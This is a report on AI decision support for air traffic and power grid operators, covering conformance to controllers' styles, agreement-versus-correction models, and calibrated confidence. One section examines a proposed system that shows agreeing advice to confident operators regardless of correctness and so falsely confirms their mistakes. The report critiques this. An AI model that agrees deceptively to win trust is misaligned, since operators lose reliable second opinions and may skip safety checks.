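An AI can pursue the same goals as an operator but solve problems differently. When two aircraft are on converging paths, for example, an air traffic controller can turn either one left or right to pass in front of or behind the other. Several of these solutions are usually safe, and controllers prefer some to others. If an AI proposes one the controller would not have chosen, the controller has to work out, often within seconds, whether it is better or a mistake.

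Conformance could spare controllers this work. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines it as a match in both the solution and the AI's apparent reasoning, such as turning aircraft A behind aircraft B because A is slower. The reasoning is "apparent" because controllers can't see how the software reached its solution and have to infer this from what it proposes.

The idea arose because controllers had rejected several earlier tools for resolving conflicts between aircraft. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, tried to avoid this with CORA, which drew on a library of controllers' own strategies and listed several solutions to each conflict. In small trials, controllers liked CORA overall but spent a lot of time searching the list for the solution they preferred. Preferences also varied by place. Controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö tended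 to change their altitude. An AI modelled on the average controller may therefore match few individual controllers well.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A European project called MUFASA tested what would happen if an AI proposed what the air traffic controller would have done. No software could do this reliably, so the researchers simulated it with recorded solutions. Sixteen controllers in Shannon, Ireland, first resolved conflicts between aircraft by hand in two-minute simulations. A few weeks later they handled the same traffic again, disguised by rotating the map and renaming the points where aircraft leave the airspace, while a supposedly automated assistant proposed a solution to each conflict. Half of the proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's, chosen because they were different but still safe. Controllers had 15 seconds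 to accept or reject each proposal, and they said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

Participants accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also agreed more strongly with their own solutions and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9.

Heavy traffic raised acceptance from 57.0% to 74.6%, almost as much as conformance did. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure didn't fully evaluate the advice. If so, a high acceptance rate can mean that people had no time to object, and companies shouldn't treat it as a sign that an AI is good. Because all the advice in the experiment was safe, the results can't show whether conformance helps controllers tell good advice from bad.

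The researchers were most surprised by how often controllers rejected their own solutions. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports 61 rejections out of 256 (23.8%), and Westin's later account reports 64 (25%).

### Looking for the reason

Controllers might have solved the same conflict differently from one day to the next, distrusted machines, or failed to see on the display why the advice made sense. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, examined these three possibilities with 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine trainees.

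All 14 controllers resolved the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios, to test their consistency. Seven consistently turned whichever aircraft they had chosen behind the other, four consistently turned it in front, and the other three did each twice. The details were much less stable, and only three controllers consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay copies all these details, including ones the controller may have picked more or less at random, so it could look wrong to a controller who would now turn the other aircraft.

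It is hard to define when an AI's solution conforms to a controller's. Turning aircraft A behind B leaves them in the same order as turning B in front of A, so the two solutions produce the same traffic order but use different instructions. An AI that imitates a controller has to match whichever aspect mattered to the controller, and controllers often can't explain their choice beyond saying that it was obvious.

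The researchers tested whether the five experienced controllers distrusted machines. They told the controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation, although the solutions were the same. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, which left almost no room for a difference between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the solutions attributed to a human as slightly safer and more like their own. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, which is another reason to be careful with acceptance rates.

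The nine trainees tried two displays, one of which showed more about which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. They found the fuller display easier to understand but accepted advice equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. The difference was in the same direction as in Ireland, but *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports that it wasn't statistically significant. The trainees also tended to change aircraft speeds more often with the fuller display. Westin concludes that a solution recorded on one display may not be what the same person would choose on another.

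Inconsistency is the most plausible of these explanations because the researchers observed it directly, but the groups were too small to rule out the others. Whichever explanation is right, the benefit of conformance looks smaller and less certain after the follow-ups than it did in Ireland.

### Personal, group-based and optimised advice

MAHALO, a European project that ended in 2022, replaced the replays with computer-generated advice. It also tested an alternative to conformance, based on the idea that a solution might not need to resemble the controller's if the AI shows why the solution works. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They discarded faulty data from two, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

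Each controller first resolved six different conflicts by hand, six times each. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an AI that handled the routine traffic and proposed a turn for one aircraft when two were in conflict. Some of the advice was personal, following patterns in that controller's own solutions, and some came from a model trained on the whole group's solutions. The rest was optimised advice from a reinforcement-learning program, which searched for a way to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, regardless of controllers' habits.

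The researchers also varied how much the display explained. The simplest version showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also included text giving the distance the AI aimed to keep between the aircraft. Every controller saw two conflicts, A and B, under all nine combinations of advice and display. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading slightly or change it more. In Sweden they could also reject the advice and deal with the other aircraft instead.

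| Site and conflict | How far controllers agreed with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, A | more with optimised than with personal or group advice |
| Italy, B | no overall difference between the kinds of advice |
| Sweden, A | more with personal and optimised than with group advice |
| Sweden, B | more with personal and group than with optimised advice |

The controllers' responses to the advice were just as mixed. In conflict A, the Italian controllers changed the distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 nautical miles after optimised advice and 1.62 after personal advice. The Swedish controllers changed it more after optimised advice (2.02 miles) than after personal advice (0.70). More explanation had no consistent effect. Among the Italian controllers in conflict B, it raised agreement with group advice but lowered agreement with optimised and personal advice.

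The results contradict each other partly because "optimised" meant something different at each site. In Italy, the program's target distance between aircraft was 6.6 or 7.7 miles, depending on the conflict, and its advice came early. In Sweden, the target was more than 10 miles and the advice came much later. The required minimum in this kind of airspace is 5 miles, so the advice in Sweden kept aircraft about twice as far apart as necessary, and the controllers tended to reduce the distance.

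Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site by whether their usual distance was close to the optimised advice or further from it. The closer group generally responded better. When the display explained more, that group's ratings tended to stay the same or rise, while the other group's tended to fall. This makes sense, because a controller who can see that the AI's target is 10 miles can also see that 7 would be enough. An explanation helps people judge advice, and sometimes that lowers their opinion of it.

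A more basic problem with the personal advice was that six solutions to each conflict were too few to train a stable model of one person, so the researchers built the personal models by hand from whatever patterns they could find. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, direction or distance. In Italy's conflict A, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preferences than the personal advice was. This isn't evidence against conformance, because the personal advice apparently didn't match their preferences. It is also only weak evidence for conformance, since people may say that a solution resembles their own simply because they like it.

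The scenarios lasted two and a half minutes, and the main experiment used only two conflicts. With seven measures at two sites, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Like MUFASA, MAHALO mostly measured how controllers responded to advice rather than how good their decisions were. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project, fairly reports that personalisation affected controllers but "not in a uniform direction".

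In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) are more confident. They state in their guidelines for future systems that controllers are more likely to accept personalised advice, and that advice based on a group's preferences adds no benefit. The Swedish results for conflict B don't fit the second claim well. But Cocchioni and colleagues also say that imitating the operator shouldn't be the main aim, and that an AI should look for the best solution, adapt it to the operator where appropriate, and explain itself when it goes against the operator's preferences.

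The distance between aircraft would suit this sort of adaptation. A controller could set a preferred distance of 7 miles, and the AI could look for the most efficient solution that keeps aircraft that far apart. The AI wouldn't need a model of the controller's habits, and the controller could see and change the setting. The AI would still have to respect the 5-mile minimum.

Personalisation also has drawbacks for other controllers. Westin points out that a controller who takes over a shift has to understand what the previous one was doing and why, which is easier if everybody works in similar ways. According to CORDIS, advice can also steer people towards one way of solving a problem. MAHALO's AI always turned a single aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. For these reasons, a control room may do better to compare the AI with a professional standard than with each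 person's habits. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) does this by having instructors assess AI agents on a curriculum for trainee controllers.

### When agreement competes with correction

An AI that always agrees with the operator can't correct mistakes, but one that often disagrees may lose the operator's trust, and then its corrections won't help either. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model this dilemma mathematically in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* They call agreement with the operator "alignment", which this report calls conformance.

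Their model divides cases by how confident the operator is. Above some threshold the operator is sure, and follows their own judgement whatever the AI recommends. Below it the operator is unsure, and follows the AI with probability

*r = 1 − D*

where *D* is the share of the *sure* cases in which the AI contradicts the operator. If the AI contradicts a sure operator 30% of the time, the operator will follow it in only 70% of the unsure cases. This differs from the model behind expected team utility, in which people decide whether to accept advice by looking at the AI's confidence.

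Write *H* for the operator's error rate and *M* for the AI's. In unsure cases, the team makes the AI's errors with probability 1 − *D* and the operator's with probability *D*, so its error rate is

*(1 − D) × M<sub>unsure</sub> + D × H<sub>unsure</sub> = M<sub>unsure</sub> + (H<sub>unsure</sub> − M<sub>unsure</sub>) × D*

Adding the sure cases gives Amin and colleagues' formula:

*team loss = H<sub>sure</sub> + M<sub>unsure</sub> + (H<sub>unsure</sub> − M<sub>unsure</sub>) × D*

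The formula leaves out how common each kind of case is. To get an overall error rate, one has to multiply the first term by the share of sure cases and the rest by the share of unsure cases.

Suppose a grid operator is sure in 60% of cases and wrong in 10% of those. In the other 40%, the operator is unsure and would be wrong 40% of the time, while the AI would be wrong only 10% of the time. Alone, the operator errs in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22% of all cases. With the AI, the result depends on how often it contradicts the operator in the sure cases:

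| AI contradicts the sure operator | Unsure operator follows the AI | Team's errors in unsure cases | Team's errors in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 95% | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 13% | 11.2% |
| 30% | 70% | 19% | 13.6% |

Going from 5% to 30% adds 30 mistakes in every 1,000 cases, although the AI's advice in the unsure cases is exactly as good as before.

Amin and colleagues also prove that a single model can't be the best at both agreeing and correcting if the two tasks need different settings. A toy model with one adjustable number, *x*, shows why. Suppose it agrees best with sure operators at *x* = 0 and corrects unsure ones best at *x* = 1, with a loss of *x*² for agreement and (1 − *x*)² for correction. At *x* = 0.5, a tiny step towards *x* = 0 raises the correction loss by as much as it lowers the agreement loss. At *x* = 0.1 it raises the correction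 loss by 9 times as much, and at *x* = 0.01 by 99 times as much. The ratio grows because there is little agreement left to gain near *x* = 0, while each step still makes the corrections worse.

Real models have many adjustable numbers, and the theorem sets a minimum for this exchange rate:

*correction lost per unit of agreement gained ≥ (λ / κ) × (d<sub>c</sub> / d<sub>a</sub>) × (−cos φ)*

Here *d<sub>a</sub>* is the distance from the model's current settings to the ones that agree best, and *d<sub>c</sub>* is the distance to the ones that correct best. The angle *φ* measures how much the two aims conflict, and −cos *φ* is 1 when they are directly opposed. The factor *λ* depends on how sharply the losses curve, and *κ* is 2*α* − 1, where *α* is the sure operator's accuracy. As the model approaches the best agreement, *d<sub>a</sub>* shrinks towards zero and the exchange rate grows without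 limit, provided the two aims remain opposed.

The proof covers logistic loss, a common training target for yes-or-no predictions, with a penalty on large settings. The conflict arises because the same settings have to serve both kinds of case, so how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how flexible the model is. A large model that could recognise where operators are usually sure might learn to treat those cases differently and perform close to the best possible on both.

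### Switching between two models

Amin and colleagues address this problem by training two models. One learns to give the same answer as the person, right or wrong, from cases where people are confident. The other learns to give the correct answer, mainly from cases where people are unsure. Ideally, the system would show advice from the model that matches the operator's confidence. It usually has no measure of that confidence, so it shows advice from whichever model is more confident. They prove that this shortcut does almost as well as the ideal, assuming each model's confidence is a good indicator of which kind of case it is.

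They tested the remedy on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| Adviser | AI alone is right | Team is right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI, trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correcting model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
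| Two models with the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The two models together improved the team's accuracy by 6.0 percentage points over the standard AI and by 4.2 points over the best single model. With the agreeing model alone, the team did worse than people without AI. People came to trust that model on the objects and then followed its poor advice on the dogs.

Amin and colleagues tested these AIs with simulated people. They collected 4,644 human judgements of 500 images, used them to simulate people's answers and confidence, and then applied their own reliance rule to decide when the simulated people followed the AI's advice. The test shows that the remedy works if this rule is right, but it can't confirm the rule itself.

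The comparison also confounds agreement with accuracy. Amin and colleagues stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, to leave people something to contribute. Combining two specialists then produced an adviser that was right 82.6% of the time, almost 13 percentage points more than the standard AI. A more accurate adviser would probably help the team whether or not it tended to agree with people. A fairer test would compare the combined specialists with a single, equally accurate AI that isn't designed to agree with people.

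### If a sure operator sometimes listens

The reliance rule assumes that a sure operator never changes their mind, so correcting a confident mistake cannot help. It even does harm, because the correction counts as a contradiction and reduces trust. Suppose the AI in the grid example is always right in the sure cases. It then contradicts the operator in the 10% of those cases where the operator is wrong, and the team errs in 11.2% of all cases. An AI that repeated the operator's mistakes would never contradict them, and the team would err in only 10.0% of all cases, so under the formula the company should prefer that AI.

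This conclusion is fragile. If sure operators accept a correction with probability *q*, the team with the truthful AI errs in

*0.6 × 10% × (1 − q) + 0.4 × 13% = 11.2% − 6% × q*

of cases. This is less than 10.0% as soon as *q* is above 0.2. So if sure operators reconsider even a little more than one time in five, the truthful AI is better. If a confident mistake does five times as much harm as another mistake, one time in 25 is enough. Confident mistakes could well be the worse ones in a control room, since an operator who has doubts is more likely to run a check or keep redispatch available.

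A less reliable AI would need more cooperation. Suppose it is wrong in 5% of the sure cases, independently of the operator, and there are only two possible answers. It then contradicts the operator in 14% of the sure cases, and about a third of those contradictions are wrong. If operators can't tell which, they would have to accept 56% of them before this AI beat the one that always agrees. Whether an AI should contradict a sure operator therefore depends mostly on how good it is in those cases, and on whether it can give the operator a way to recognise a valid correction. (Showing its confidence is one way, which the next section takes up.)

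Amin and colleagues cite some evidence for their premise, including several experiments in which people's trust in an AI depended heavily on whether it agreed with them when they felt confident. In one of these, by Lu and Yin, people received little feedback on how well the AI was performing, so agreement was the best clue they had. A grid operator can often get feedback quickly by running the plan in a simulator. Yet under the reliance rule, the AI loses as much trust for contradicting the operator when it proves right as when it proves wrong.

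The air traffic experiments suggest people are more open to other solutions than the rule implies. In MUFASA, controllers accepted more than half of the solutions that differed from their own. But nobody asked them how sure they were, and they may have accepted a different solution because it was also safe, without thinking their own was wrong. Amin and colleagues' model has only one right answer per case, so disagreement always means the operator or the AI is wrong. To test the premise properly, researchers would have to record operators' decisions and confidence before showing them the AI's advice, and include cases where the operator is sure and wrong.

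### Is agreeable advice honest?

When an operator is sure, the two-model system shows advice from a model trained to predict what people in that position think. An operator who believes this is an independent judgement will take it as confirmation. In the grid example, an AI that always agreed would confirm 60 mistakes in every 1,000 cases. Under the formula, this does no harm, since a sure operator would have gone ahead anyway. But an operator who has just received a second opinion may skip the six-minute check in the simulator. If false reassurance raised the error rate in sure cases from 10% to only 12%, the team would err in 11.2% of all cases, and the agreeing AI would lose its whole advantage over the truthful one.

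Amin and colleagues don't discuss honesty. They justify agreeable advice by arguing that people who lose trust in an AI ignore it "precisely when it is most needed". One could add in their defence that the operator always makes the final decision, and that most of the agreeable advice is correct because operators who are sure are usually right. Human colleagues also earn trust by agreeing about easy cases. But a good colleague agrees because they have looked at the case and reached the same conclusion. If they had decided to agree before looking, the operator would learn nothing from the agreement about whether the plan was safe.

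Westin admits that conformance can raise trust regardless of how well a system performs, so behaviour people like can conceal poor results. He asks whether it is ethical to influence people in this way at all, and suggests looking to ethical guidelines for persuasive technology. But controllers may not use a tool until they trust it, and may need to use it before they can trust it. He and his colleagues therefore propose that a new system should at first give advice in the operator's own style, then gradually move towards better solutions as trust grows.

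This proposal is easier to defend than the two-model system if the early advice is good and the operators know the plan. A company could tell them that the AI will choose the safe solution closest to their usual one for the first three months, and will also propose others after that. If it didn't tell them, the operators would extend trust they had formed under one policy to advice that followed another. The same objection applies to Amin and colleagues' system, which changes policy from one case to the next without any sign on the screen.

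A more honest system could give no advice when the operator is sure. Because it would never contradict a sure operator, Amin and colleagues' formula gives it the same 10.0% error rate as constant agreement, without false confirmation, if silence doesn't reduce trust. If operators asked for advice when they wanted it, the system wouldn't have to guess how sure they were. But silence might build less trust than visible agreement, and it would leave confident mistakes uncorrected. The AI could make an exception when it has evidence the operator can check, such as a simulator run in which the operator's plan overloads a second line.

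How far an AI can honestly follow the operator's habits depends on the kind of question. If turning either of two aircraft would be equally safe and efficient, the AI can propose the controller's usual choice without misleading anyone. TenneT limited the first version of GridOptions to strategies its operators already understood, which is also honest as long as those operators know that better plans may exist. But whether a power line will overload at 14:40 is a question of fact, and an AI that predicts an overload should tell the operator, even if the operator is sure it won't happen.

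## When the AI's confidence helps the operator

An operator who disagrees with an AI's warning has to judge whether the AI is right this time. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice. The operator needs a signal that is higher when the AI is more likely to be right. Knowing that the AI is right in 90% of cases doesn't help much, because that figure is the same for every warning. Many AI systems provide such a signal as a percentage, although Leyli-abadi and colleagues list measures of uncertainty among what AI tools for grid control rooms still need.

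### What a calibrated percentage tells the operator

Suppose an AI warns of possible overloads 500 times in a year and attaches a percentage to each warning.

| AI's confidence | Warnings | Overloads if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 |

This AI is *calibrated*, meaning that 90% of the cases it rates at 90% turn out as predicted, and the same holds for its other ratings. If it gave 100 warnings at 90% and only 70 were right, it would be overconfident.

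If the AI's confidence is calibrated, the operator can use it to decide whether to act. Suppose redispatch costs €15,000 and reliably prevents an overload that would otherwise cost €60,000 in emergency measures. If *p* is the AI's stated probability of an overload, redispatch is worthwhile when *p* × €60,000 is more than €15,000, which means when *p* is above 25%. The operator should order it at 60% and 90%, but not at 20%. No rule does better than a threshold like this for an operator who has no other information.

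An AI's confidence can be calibrated without helping the operator tell right warnings from wrong ones. Half of the 500 warnings were right, so an AI that gave 50% every time would also be calibrated. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones *discrimination*. On some of its datasets, the AI's confidence was about the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

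### Two opinions from one forecast

Operators usually have other information, some of which the AI also has. Suppose an overload has a 50% chance before considering any evidence, the operator's evidence raises it to 80%, and the AI then also shows 80%. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply (4 to 1 times 4 to 1 is 16 to 1), and the chance rises to 94%. If both relied on the same weather forecast, the AI has added nothing and the chance is still 80%, but the operator can't tell from the AI's percentage alone which case applies.

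In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, while the clinical history did. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

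Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In their model, the first error can waste the AI's advice, but only the second can make it harmful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also concludes that an informative AI can worsen people's decisions when they treat shared evidence as independent.

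Even perfect reasoning wouldn't solve the whole problem. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn the percentages from two or more calibrated advisers into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the most confident adviser. They prove that any such rule will in some situations do worse than the least accurate adviser, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The rule can safely depart from that adviser only to defer to another who is completely certain, because a calibrated adviser who is certain is always right.

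An adviser who is right in 95% of the cases rated 95% may be right far less often in those where the other adviser disagrees. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires more information, such as data on how the advisers' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes.

### How a sensible rule misses the best decision

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) models how a person uses an AI's stated confidence to make a decision. The AI sees some of the facts, such as line loads and forecasts. The operator may also see others, such as a crew in a substation. The operator forms a confidence *h* that the answer is yes, and the AI gives its own confidence *b*. The operator then chooses *t*, which is 1 (act) or 0 (don't). The outcome *y* is 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and the payoff is *u(t, y)*.

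Suppose the AI proposes a switching plan, and the operator can either spend six minutes checking it (*t* = 1) or go straight to redispatch (*t* = 0). If the plan works (*y* = 1), checking it gains 3 units by avoiding redispatch. If it doesn't, checking it wastes time worth 2 units. Redispatch counts as zero. If the plan works with probability *p*, checking it is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected waste:

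*3p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/5 = 40%*

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision-maker rational if higher confidence never makes them less willing to act. An operator who would check a plan at some *h* and *b* would also check it if either were higher and everything else stayed the same. This requirement is modest because the operator doesn't need to calculate odds, only to understand that higher values mean more confidence.

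The rule fails on the invented record of 200 proposals from the discussion of what alignment means. The table below repeats that record and adds the percentage a repaired AI would show.

| AI's original confidence | Operator was sure | Operator had doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 of 75 worked; repaired: 96% | 8 of 25 worked; repaired: 32% |
| 60% | 35 of 50 worked; repaired: 70% | 25 of 50 worked; repaired: 50% |

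Only the doubted plans that the AI rates at 80% fall below the 40% threshold, so the best policy is to refuse those and check all the others, which earns 310 units. But a rational operator, in the sense above, can't follow this policy, because it checks doubted plans that the AI rates at 60% and refuses those it rates at 80%. A rational operator can check everything, which earns 300, or only the plans they feel sure about, which earns 285.

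The problem appears only when one considers the AI's original percentages and the operator's confidence together. Separately, the percentages are calibrated and the operator's confidence is informative, since 86% of the plans they were sure about worked, compared with only 44% of those they doubted.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such cases exist. In their proof, at one level of AI confidence, a yes is likely when the operator is moderately confident and unlikely when the operator is very confident. They also show that a better model needn't help. Even if the AI gives the exact probability of the outcome given its inputs, every rational policy can fall short of the best one, because the operator's confidence depends partly on facts missing from those inputs.

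### Calibrating within each level of the operator's confidence

Their solution is the human-aligned confidence defined earlier: *P(h, b)*, which is how often the answer is yes at confidence levels *h* and *b*, must never fall when either level rises. If this holds, some rational policy is as good as the best possible one. If it fails by at most *α*, some rational policy comes within

*α × [ u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0)) ]*

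of the best. In the example, the largest violation is 50% − 32%, so *α* is 0.18. The bracket is 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 6, which guarantees a loss of no more than 1.08 units per proposal. The actual loss is 10 units in 200 proposals, or 0.05 each. A small alignment error is therefore reassuring, but a large one may cost very little, depending on how common the awkward cases are.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately within each level of the operator's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. If the calibration is perfect, then when the AI shows *b*, the answer is yes in a share *b* of cases, whatever the operator's confidence *h* is. So *P(h, b) = b*, and a higher percentage from the AI can never go with a lower chance of yes.

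The repaired percentages in the table are the success rates in the four cells. An operator who checks every plan above 40% now earns the full 310 units. But the AI needs the operator's confidence level before it shows a number, and two operators may see different numbers for the same plan. Operators also need to know that the number already includes their doubts. A doubtful operator who sees 50% and lowers it again to 35% will refuse a plan worth checking.

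A company could instead let software combine the person's judgment with the AI's. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that common methods for doing this don't preserve the person's calibration. In its setting, the software receives the person's answer but not how sure they were. The paper also considers software that sends each case to either the person or the AI. This software must identify where each is better, which may be impossible if the person relies on information that isn't available to the software. Agarwal and colleagues are more positive about dividing up cases this way. They calculate that most cases in their study should go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better.

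### Testing the idea with cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for evidence in an existing dataset of 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. When people saw the AI's confidence, they moved their own in the same direction, consistent with the model's assumption. They did better with the AI than without it on all four tasks, but beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was best. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recommend caution because the tasks also differed in many other ways.

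They then ran an experiment with 703 participants, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, a computer picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card and stated how confident they were. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess. Each correct final guess earned a point worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

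The AI was calibrated by design. For each percentage it showed, half of the piles contained somewhat more red cards than that and half somewhat fewer. The researchers varied its alignment by choosing which cards participants saw, in four groups of about 100 people each. The first group saw a fair sample. The second saw cards biased away from the AI's percentage, so that if the pile was redder than the AI indicated, the sample was redder still. The third saw cards biased towards the percentage. The fourth saw the same kind of cards as the third, but with the AI's percentages corrected using data from 302 other participants.

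| Cards shown | Largest alignment error |
|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI's percentage | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the AI's percentage | 0.20 |
| Biased towards it, with repaired percentages | 0.12 |

The researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the majority colour in the whole pile. When their first guess was wrong, participants in the first two groups switched to the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third. When their first guess was right, they kept it 1 or 2 points less often. The repair raised both rates by 2 points. The evidence was strong for keeping right guesses but weak for correcting wrong ones.

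The gain of 15 points probably overstates the effect of alignment. The third group's cards were biased towards the AI's percentage and so repeated the AI's errors. Participants therefore tended to be wrong when the AI was wrong, and the AI couldn't correct them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also report that the best accuracy a rational player could have reached barely differed between groups, so the limit in their theorem can't explain much of the gain. The fourth group is a cleaner test because only the percentages changed, and its gain was 2 points. But the 15-point gain still matters for control rooms, because an operator and an AI that rely on the same forecast are in much the same position as the third group.

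### Learning when to trust the percentage

The theorem proves that a good rational policy exists, but not that operators will find it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly a learner could find it through experience. The paper measures *regret*, the total payoff the learner loses over *T* decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start.

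Suppose operators have 4 levels of confidence and the AI has 10. Without alignment, a learner may have to discover the right decision separately for each of the 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, the best policy has a threshold for each of the operator's levels: act if the AI's confidence is above it. The learner then has only 4 numbers to find, and every case at a given level helps to find one of them. In the worst case, leaving out constant factors, the regret is

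*without alignment: at least √(H × B × T)*

*with perfect alignment: at most √(H × T × log T)*

where *H* and *B* are the numbers of levels. If the AI reports 100 levels of confidence instead of 10, the first bound rises by a factor of about 3.2, while the second stays the same.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment had lower regret than one that didn't in every case except predicting incomes from census data. None of the data were perfectly aligned, but the algorithms only needed a higher AI percentage to mean a higher chance of the predicted outcome at each level of human confidence. The census data clearly violated this weaker condition. The learners were all programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people learn faster from aligned advice, though a simpler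 policy is probably easier for people too.

The result also assumes that the learner finds out what happened whichever decision they made. But in a control room, an operator who chooses redispatch doesn't see whether the switching plan would have worked. Engineers can often work this out later by running the plan in a simulator with the measured flows, but they can't learn everything this way, such as whether the switching would have endangered a crew.

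### How well the assumptions fit a control room

**Yes-or-no outcomes.** A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a line is overloaded, doesn't distinguish a line at 101% of its limit from one at 130%, though only the second is an emergency. Operators also choose among several plans. One can split such a choice into yes-or-no questions, such as whether each plan keeps every line below 100%, but this loses information about how badly a plan might fail. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think their theory could extend to more than two outcomes, and say the main difficulty is finding suitable conditions on the payoffs.

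**What operators say about their confidence.** The repair requires operators to commit to a view before they see the AI's number. This takes time and may change how they use the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who judged first were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted them. They felt confident when they rejected wrong advice, but when they correctly accepted good advice, they felt no more confident than when they made mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. This is a weaker form of the pattern in Amin and colleagues' model, where an operator who is sure never changes their mind.

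What an operator means by "fairly sure" may also change over time. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes 40 times alone, 40 times with an AI and 40 times alone again. Their confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there without the AI, although less so when they learned immediately whether each answer was right. If the same happens in a control room, the confidence levels that developers used for the repair will gradually change in meaning.

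Practising with an AI that understates its confidence can help people judge their own. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of blood cells showed signs of cancer, and practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Some saw calibrated percentages, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, while others saw more cautious ones that understated the AI's accuracy. Only the group shown the cautious percentages became better calibrated when later working without the AI, with their average calibration error falling by about a third. A control room may therefore have to choose between the percentages that best support today's decision and those that best train its operators.

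**Rational updating.** The radiologists who gave the AI too little weight could still have been rational in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's sense, as long as higher AI confidence never made them less willing to follow it. Participants in the card game met this standard on average. But a policy that meets it can still be poor, and underweighting appears to be common. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds it, with an AI that gives recommendations in words.

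**Having enough data** is the hardest assumption to meet. In the table of 200 proposals, 8 of the 25 doubted plans that the AI rated at 80% worked, or 32%. With so few cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 50%. The company couldn't tell whether such plans were worth checking.

Estimating a rate near 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 cases. Four levels of operator confidence and five of AI confidence make 20 combinations, which require 4,920 cases in total if the cases are spread evenly. A control room that receives three serious proposals a day would need four and a half years to collect them. In practice the cases are spread unevenly, and the rare combinations, such as a confident operator facing a very doubtful AI, are often the most important. In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's formula for the amount of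 data needed, halving the tolerated error quadruples the requirement, and halving the share of cases at the operator's rarest level of confidence doubles it.

The card game results justify this pessimism. The repair used about 6,200 games after exclusions, and the researchers knew the exact share of red cards in every pile, which is more informative than a single outcome. The repair still removed less than half of the largest alignment error.

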